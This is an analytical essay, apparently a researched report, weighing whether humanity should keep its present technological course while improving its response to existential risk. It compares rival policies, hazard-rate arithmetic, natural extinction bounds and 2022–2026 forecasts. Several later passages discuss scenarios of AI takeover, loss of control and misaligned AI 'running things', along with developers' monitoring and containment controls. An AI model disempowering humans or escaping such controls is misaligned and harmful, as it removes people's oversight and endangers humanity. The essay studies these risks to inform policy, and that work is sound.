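# Continuing on the Present Course with Better Responses to Existential Risk: Is It a Reasonable Default?

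## What is the policy, and what are the alternatives to it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Possible sources include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these dangers come from technologies that people also want for good reasons, so deciding how to respond partly means deciding how to develop technology in general. Humanity could stop or slow some of this development, speed it up, or change who governs it. It could also carry on much as it does now and put far more effort into surviving the results.

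The continuing policy is to stay on the present course while putting more effort into responding to existential risk. It requires fewer people to change what they are doing than any alternative does. Partly for that reason, many people treat it as the default, the policy to follow unless someone gives good enough reasons to depart from it. Others dispute that it should be the default.

### Two claims in one policy

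The continuing policy is that humanity should keep developing technology on roughly its present course but respond better to existential risks than it does now. Some people accept only the first of these claims, and others only the second.

In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, Max Daniel (2021) compared two groups who agree that the Industrial Revolution did enormous good. Progress studies is a loose movement of writers, economists and founders who fear that science and growth are slowing. Longtermist effective altruists give great weight to the far future and worry more about mismanaged progress. Daniel wrote that progress advocates tend to think either that the dangers are not real or that little besides more innovation would reduce them. Someone with that view would stay on the present course and see little to improve in the response to existential risk. Jason Crawford, a progress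 writer, replied that this was a good summary, but his own position was softer. He welcomed researchers thinking about safety before disasters happen, though he did not know what a practical programme would consist of. He offered both camps a common goal that also summarises the policy of continuing, to "find safe ways to continue making progress".

Other people reject the present course because they want a better response to existential risk. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the status quo in AI is a race among a handful of unencumbered companies for market share and investors' cash, and "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". On that view, no amount of extra safety work makes up for the race.

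Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made one of the clearest statements of both claims together in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He called voluntary safety measures by companies an easy choice and government rules necessary to some extent. He wanted those rules to be simple and light, because regulation can destroy economic value or backfire, and it coerces people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He thought the constructive course was to press for "limited rules while we learn whether or not there is evidence" for stronger ones, and that there was a decent chance much stronger action would eventually make sense. His policy is a default in the strict sense because it includes a condition for leaving it.

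Amodei soon decided that the evidence had arrived. In June he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that regulators should treat the most capable models somewhat as they treat aircraft. He wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He kept to the policy as he had put it in January for about eight months, until he called for slowing AI down on 12 September.

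The purpose of a delay is a workable way to tell a better response from a change of course. Holding back a model because it failed a safety check is a better response, while holding back AI capabilities across the industry so that safety work can catch up is pacing, a rival policy. Many real measures are close to the line. A compulsory test that most models pass might delay a release by a few weeks, but the same test with a high enough bar would amount to a halt.

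### How danger adds up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity might die out before it reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature feasibly achievable. It might survive but never reach maturity, which he calls permanent stagnation. It might reach maturity in a dismal and irreparable form. Or it might reach maturity in good shape and later ruin its prospects.

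A never-ending ban on dangerous technology could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition even if it killed no one, because it could leave humanity in permanent stagnation. Stopping is therefore not automatically the safer choice, though this depends on the values behind the definition. A reader who sees no great loss in a peaceful world that never spreads through space won't count stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and a long halt will then look much better.

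To compare policies one also has to add danger up over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Write it h(t). The chance of getting through a very short interval dt is then 1 − h(t)dt, and multiplying these chances together over a whole period gives e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the rate over the period. So the probability of catastrophe is

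P = 1 − e^(−H)

At a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard H over a year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the later months carry danger only for a world that survived the earlier ones. Over ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent. At any constant rate above zero, P approaches 100 percent over time, so a long future requires a hazard rate that keeps falling.

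H grows for different reasons with different dangers. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Step risk, also called transition risk, is the danger of moving to a new technology, however long the move takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom, uses asteroids to illustrate state risk. Unless people can deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest step risk. State risk gives people a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. With step risk, whether to hurry or wait depends on whether delay makes the step safer.

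An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between state risk and step risk. Suppose nuclear war and similar dangers carry a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, which ends for good if the world safely builds superintelligence, AI far beyond the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose also that building it carries a step risk of 10 percent today and 5 percent after fifty years of preparation. Building it now means a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting means about a 4.9 percent chance over the fifty years and then 5 percent at the step, or 9.6 percent altogether, which is nearly the same. If the state risk were twice as high, the total risk of waiting would be 14 percent. If the state risk stayed at 0.1 percent but preparation cut the step risk to 1 percent, the total would be about 6 percent, and waiting would be clearly safer. Nobody has good measurements of these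 quantities, so people who agree on every principle can still disagree about whether to wait.

The EA Forum entry goes further, arguing that most existential risk lies in transitions because human activity causes most of the risk and human-made risks tend to be step risks. This inference is not rigorous. Nuclear war is a human-made risk, but it is a state risk because it lasts as long as the arsenals do. AI may also turn out to be partly a state risk, since running millions of imperfectly controlled systems would carry a small risk every day, long after the first of them arrived.

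### The rivals

Five alternatives come up repeatedly.

| Policy | What changes | What its supporters fear most |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing with better responses | Protective work grows while development keeps its course | Catastrophe, and the loss of what progress brings |
| Faster development | Research and growth speed up generally | Stagnation, and a world without the knowledge or wealth to defend itself |
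| Pacing | AI capabilities grow more slowly, on purpose | Capabilities that outrun safety work |
| Halt | Development of more capable AI stops, for a time or indefinitely | AI that nobody can control |
| Giving up other dangerous technologies | Researchers abandon certain lines of work altogether | Mass destruction within the reach of small groups |
| Far-reaching change in world governance | States hand some power over technology to a common authority | Races that no state or company can leave alone |

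Some supporters of faster development acknowledge the risks. Crawford accepted that huge dangers might lie ahead but doubted that slowing down would reduce them, since more knowledge, technology and wealth might protect us better. Another participant in the discussion of Daniel's post recalled the investor Peter Thiel telling an early effective altruism conference that a stagnating rich world was on a one-way path to apocalypse, while a world that innovates has at least a chance.

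The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives a working definition of pacing as governing when AI systems above a given level of capability may appear in a given jurisdiction. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They left open whether to use those tools to slow down. A halt goes further than pacing and stops the growth of capabilities.

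These policies can be combined. A government could slow AI and speed up vaccines, for example. This is differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government that only speeds up protective technologies is still following the continuing policy, but if it also slows dangerous ones, it moves towards pacing or giving a technology up. Differential development is harder to apply than to describe. A commenter on Daniel's post complained that accounts of which fields to speed up and which to slow down remain speculative, even though the stakes are extreme.

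The best-known case for giving up technologies is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which he co-founded. Joy saw a new kind of danger in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Unlike an atomic bomb, which needs rare materials and large facilities and explodes only once, an engineered organism or a tiny self-copying machine can multiply, and Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to make one. He rejected defensive shields. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it might itself attack the biosphere. He also rejected escape into space, because it would leave most people behind. The "only realistic alternative" he saw was relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting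 the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent for his proposal. The United States unilaterally abandoned its programme, reasoning that such weapons were hard to create but easy for others to copy, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Joy admitted that his own proposal would be harder to police, because companies pursue the new technologies for profit and because verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one. The precedent is also weaker than he suggested. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a large weapons programme for years afterwards, and the convention has never had an inspection body. Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought a breakthrough in molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen.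 He also expected computers powerful enough to support an intelligent robot by 2030, which no longer seems far-fetched.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy within months in *Promise and Peril*. He held that the developments were inevitable and that people should meet them with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. This is an early form of the continuing policy, but basing it on inevitability is awkward, because if nobody can change the course, keeping to it is not a choice that needs defending. Anyone who recommends the policy over its rivals has to suppose that at least some of those rivals are possible.

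Proposals to change world governance are older still. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, on which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked, proposed that states hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. It led to the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations that June. The plan failed, and as Joy tells it, the chance to avoid an arms race was lost very quickly. Recent proposals for AI are more modest. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

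### Rowing and steering

In the 2021 Cold Takes post *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about the long-run future, compares the world to a ship. The comparison helps to classify these policies. People who want to improve life on board disagree about how. Rowers want to move faster towards wherever the ship is going, through science, technology and growth. Steerers look ahead and try to reach a better destination. Anchorers want to hold the ship in place. Others work for equity, meaning fairer relations among the passengers, and mutineers want to replace the ship's leaders and the system behind them.

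In Karnofsky's terms, the continuing policy keeps rowing (advancing technology and growth) at the present rate and adds much more steering (foreseeing and avoiding dangers). A halt is anchoring applied to a single technology. Pacing is close to the one kind of anchoring that Karnofsky finds constructive, which is making change gradual enough for people to correct course as they go. A new world order for technology looks like mutiny, but most of its supporters want it in order to avoid a particular danger, so they are steering too. Equity matters under all of these policies, since the gains from any of them could be shared well or badly.

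Karnofsky judges each activity by its record. His case for rowing is that life has improved for the vast majority of people over the last couple of hundred years, though he does not know why rowing works. He is much less sure how things were going before the Industrial Revolution, and he would be cautious about a dramatic acceleration of progress. That caveat greatly weakens the historical case for keeping the present course in AI, because the last two centuries contain no example of the acceleration that AI companies now expect from automating their own research.

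He thinks the record of steering is poor. Communism, for example, aimed explicitly at a distant utopia, and people who searched for cases in which someone foresaw a development more than ten or twenty years away and successfully changed it found few. Karnofsky favours steering anyway. He argues that for most of history nobody could see what lay ahead, whereas climate change and advanced AI are now visible enough to prepare for.

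One reply is that this verdict on steering fails to distinguish foreseeing a danger from designing a way to avoid it. People have often foreseen dangers well. Marx's fear that unchecked capitalism would impoverish workers was not foolish, and labour movements that drew on socialist ideas helped to keep it from coming true. The disasters came from states that were certain of a grand design and rebuilt whole societies to fit it. Abolitionists and civil rights campaigners had narrower, more concrete aims and did much better. If that pattern holds, preparing for pandemics is safer than redesigning world government, and banning a few dangerous experiments is safer than trying to slow a whole field. This favours the continuing policy, with its piecemeal improvements, over more sweeping alternatives.

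The pattern rests on a few cases chosen in hindsight. Movements that misjudged the future mostly vanished, so few people remember to count them. The successes also corrected wrongs that were already visible, such as slavery, so they did not require forecasting. These cases show that narrow reform can work, but they do little to answer Karnofsky's complaint about foresight.

### The present course for AI in December 2026

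In AI, the present course means that a few companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compete to build ever more capable systems, largely under rules they write themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes controls at three stages: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse after public release. Stronger safeguards apply when a model crosses a capability threshold, as happened in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company voluntarily admitted assessors from four outside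 organisations. Governments ask for less. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and the Speaker of the House pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of this duty uncertain and notes that OpenAI did not report one incident in May. In early December VandeHei and Allen wrote that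 the autumn's appeals for oversight had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement".

Every part of that description is changing. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. It said it was still working on the framework for this documentation. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

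Continuing on the present course keeps an arrangement in which competing companies set the speed of AI progress and governments mostly advise. If AI takes over AI research, that arrangement could remain exactly as it is while progress becomes several times faster. Anyone who wanted to hold progress at its 2026 speed would then have to slow it down. A preference for the status quo therefore gives the policy less support than it seems to, because AI would keep changing under it.

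## How dangerous is the present course, and how well is the danger known?

Whether continuing on the present course is a reasonable default depends partly on how dangerous it is. Estimates range from less than one chance in 87,000 per year for human extinction from all natural causes combined to about one in ten over the next year for an AI takeover. The strength of the evidence also varies widely. The fossil record allows a fairly tight upper limit on estimates of natural risk. Estimates for nuclear war and pandemics can draw on some history, but no past event was on the scale that would end humanity's prospects. Estimates for AI depend almost entirely on judgement.

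### What long survival shows

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates natural risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Our survival that long reflects all natural dangers, including any that nobody has thought of. Adding up the risks from known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is less reliable because nobody could be sure that the list was complete.

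Suppose nature has a constant extinction rate of μ per year. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt), the same formula as for the cumulative hazard in the previous section. To find the rate at which 200,000 years of survival would be a one-in-a-million fluke, set

e^(−μt) = 0.000001

This gives μt = 13.8, and dividing by 200,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.00007, or 1 in 14,000, a year. With a threshold of one in ten instead of one in a million, μt is 2.3 and the bound is 1 in 87,000 a year. If we keep that threshold but count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the bound falls to 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a century, the three bounds are roughly 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 percent.

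Each threshold is the chance of surviving this long at a given rate. The chance that the true rate is above the bound also depends on one's beliefs before seeing the fossil evidence, but these matter little without a strong independent reason to expect a high rate.

A more serious worry is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species takes a long time to develop science, any species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, even if most species like it died young. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that early humans had to pass a further step, such as language or writing, before they could study their own record. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even if the step is extremely slow, the likelihood only changes from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt), which moves the strict bound from 1 in 14,000 to about 1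 in 12,000 and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because the few lineages that reached science in a very dangerous world would have reached it unusually fast. At an extinction rate of one in a thousand a year, typical observers would look back on about a thousand years of history, not 200,000.

The bound fails if the step always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Every observer would then have a long past, whatever the extinction rate, and could infer nothing about the rate from it. The paper rejects this possibility because human development doesn't seem to have followed a fixed schedule. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is reasonable evidence that the time isn't fixed, though it comes from one species.

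Other records are consistent with the bound and depend less on human survival. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which would be inconsistent with the looser bound if each threatened extinction. But human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

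The bound does not cover new technologies, because it applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With the one-in-ten threshold, the same formula applied to those 81 years rules out only extinction rates above about 3 percent a year, which offers little reassurance. The record of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, is too short to give a useful bound. Modern conditions can also make old dangers worse, for instance when air travel spreads a natural disease. But modern conditions would have to multiply the natural extinction risk from such a disease by at least 14 to raise it above 1 in 1,000 a year.

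Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. One of their reasons is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times the strict bound. That one-in-a-thousand figure is a contested assumption. Xia and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, mostly because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other modellers expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. Even the famine Xia and colleagues describe would leave billions alive.

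### The estimates of 2020 and 2022

The best-known list of human-made risks is in *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also helped work out the survival bound. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. His figures were judgements that he considered accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried to do better with a competition called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and competed for money. The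 hope, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, was that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups to shared estimates, but the groups did not reach agreement.

The table shows the superforecasters' median estimates beside Ord's. The two columns measure different outcomes, since a disaster can kill a tenth of humanity without ending humanity's prospects.

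| Source of danger | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters, 2022: over 10% of people killed within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 0.05% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 4% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | – |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | – |
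| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 (3%) | 0.8% |
| AI | 1 in 10 (10%) | 2.1% |
| Other known human-made dangers | 1 in 50 (2%) | – |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 (3%) | – |
| All causes | 1 in 6 (17%) | 9% |

Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is four times the superforecasters' estimate of the risk that such a pandemic kills more than a tenth of humanity. Ord's figure ought to be the lower one, because a pandemic that ended humanity's prospects would almost certainly kill that many people first. Their estimates for nuclear war are compatible if about one in forty wars of that scale would be an existential catastrophe.

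The tournament's specialists were more worried than its superforecasters. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12 percent, against the superforecasters' 2.1 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is the most careful low estimate from a large exercise, because they had heard the opposing arguments at length and had money at stake on the questions that could be checked. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is four times the looser bound on natural extinction risk for *Homo sapiens* and about forty times the bound for the genus *Homo*. Even this low estimate therefore implies that AI is probably more likely to cause human extinction than all natural risks combined.

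Some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on AI, but not a decisive one, since someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that predicted no change. People's accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to how worried they were about existential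 risk, so it gives little help in deciding whose long-run estimates to believe.

Ord's entry for unforeseen dangers is the hardest to check. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI is that analysts can't list the events they would assign probabilities to. People also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. That would make the list longer, though nobody could tell how much was still missing. History suggests the missing part can be large, since a list of threats to humanity drawn up in 1920 would have left out nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, which are most of what worries people today. Ord's 1 in 30 has no data behind it, but leaving the entry out would amount to an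 estimate of zero, which is harder to defend.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts of catastrophe, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel gave forecasts for two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

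| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent if progress is rapid, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow future, AI's share was about 30 percent. The fivefold difference in risk between the futures does not prove that speed causes the danger, since a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways too. But optimists and pessimists on the panel both argued that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

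Such smaller disasters seem likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late 2025 study, 272 experts judged that if business went on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The bar for catastrophe was similarly low, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could qualify, and a bad enough computer worm might cause such losses without killing anyone. These figures are alarming, but we can infer very little from them about the risk of extinction.

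*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result doesn't show how large they think the risk is, because someone could hold that view whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are not forecasts of disaster, although public discussion often confuses the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an earlier round of the panel's forecasts, from April and May 2026, on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel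 would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this by about 2050 if it happened at all. These forecasts may already underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert also expected the best model to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

Estimating the overall risk requires combining the two kinds of forecast. The panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. Ignoring any future in between, someone who thinks rapid progress has a one-in-five chance should put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent, which rises to 8.4 percent if the chance is four in five. So on the panel's numbers, even a large disagreement about timing only slightly more than doubles the estimated risk. Individual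 forecasters disagree by much more than that, mostly, it must be, because they expect different things to happen after powerful AI arrives.

### What individual researchers said in late 2026

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and previously headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Earlier, at OpenAI, he helped to invent the method of training AI from human feedback, and he recently joined the company's board. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In November he gave numbers, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*:

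- The risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".
- It is significantly more than 10 percent if developers move at full speed, without precautions that would significantly slow them.
- There is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues on its current path and nobody slows it.

Together, the second and third of these figures suggest roughly how likely Christiano thinks superintelligence is to lead to a takeover. If all the danger comes from superintelligence, and the total risk at full speed is well over 10 percent, then a takeover would have to follow in well over 30 percent of cases where somebody built it. Patel adds that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's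 November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up the view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. This paraphrase has no time limit, so it should not be read as Christiano's figure for the next year.

Small changes in wording can greatly change what a risk estimate means. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The objection is fair, but the same article describes the estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which cuts ten years to about four. Christiano's 10 percent looks similar but means something very different. A 10 percent chance over one year is about ten times the yearly risk of a 10 percent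 chance spread over a decade. But an AI takeover need not kill everyone, so Christiano's figure also covers a broader set of outcomes.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they discuss how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50 percent and Erdil puts it at around 20 percent, although in the conversation itself Erdil said 10 to 20 percent over three years.

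Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far software can improve itself on its own. In a software-only explosion, the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, which produces still better AI. If this loop continues for long enough, the world might get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to justify high confidence that this will happen. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027, and he thinks weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

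Even Kokotajlo's view is less extreme than people tend to report. When Patel introduced him as believing that AI will probably kill us all within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies", people will probably lose control and misaligned AI will be running things in a couple of years. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. The debate didn't settle how AI would treat people, which matters more for the size of the risk than when it takes control.

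Everyone will soon be able to check Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts, which is one advantage they have over estimates for 2100. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

### Objections to the numbers

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024) is the most thorough criticism of how the field arrives at such figures. It begins with the definitions of existential risk, which depend on values. Bostrom's, for example, counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe. The definitions also leave unclear how much of humanity's potential must be lost before the loss counts as drastic. Journalists add to the confusion by misreporting Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction. Cremer and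 Kemp want researchers to study extinction and mass death separately from the ethics of which futures are good. The forecasting panels already do something like this when they count deaths.

They also object to asking whether each danger could kill everyone by itself. Climate scientists and disaster planners treat risk as the product of a hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and their response, and study how one failure sets off others. They say a field that looks for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction" and will favour AI over climate change because speculation about AI is less constrained by facts. They add that Ord's figure for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers that was a doubtful guide to existential risk.

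The criticism of treating hazards separately is largely right, and it applies to the table above, where a pandemic that someone designs with the help of AI during a war could belong in any of three rows. Panel members who blamed AI for most of the risk argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others treated nuclear war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right, so part of their disagreement is only about labels. Accounting for these connections doesn't make the total risk smaller, because dangers that set one another off are usually worse than independent ones. The complaint about speculation also has a limit, because the alternative to speculating carefully about a technology without precedent is to ignore it. Cremer and Kemp wrote about AI as a system that nobody had built, but by late 2026 researchers could at least examine systems much closer to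 the ones they feared.

Their doubts about surveys hold up better. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. If a change of wording moves that many people past the 10 percent mark, their answers can't be precise. A larger sample doesn't help much when nobody in it has ever seen the event or can learn from having been wrong about it. Another problem is that many people who work on AI risk chose the work because they already thought the risk was high. Superforecasters don't have this problem, but they usually start from how often things happened in the past, which works badly when nothing similar has happened.

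In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do. Whether a model helps someone to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore thinks it is fundamentally wrong to imagine building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster, as people sometimes do. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can be made very small.

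Amodei's point is correct, but few forecasters deny it. A 10 percent estimate can include a guess about how people will choose, just as a forecast of road deaths includes a guess about how people will drive. If good choices are unlikely, Amodei could be right that they would make the risk very small, and his own head of alignment science could also be right that it exceeds 10 percent. Amodei also gives no number or demonstration to support his claim that the risks can be made very small, and his company depends on that claim being true. Still, his objection shows that a single probability of doom is of little help in deciding whether to continue, and that separate estimates for different courses of action would help much more.

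### How far apart the estimates are

Converting the figures to yearly rates makes them easier to compare. It also spreads each risk evenly over its period, which is a simplification, since most forecasters expect the risk from AI to change as AI systems change.

| Estimate | Outcome | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, looser bound | Extinction from natural causes | Below 0.001% |
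| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.005% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 0.02% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |

The estimates for AI differ by a factor of about 2,000. They cover different outcomes and dates, but this explains only some of the gap. Anthropic's head of alignment science gives a higher yearly chance to everyone dying than the median panel expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives to a tenth of humanity dying.

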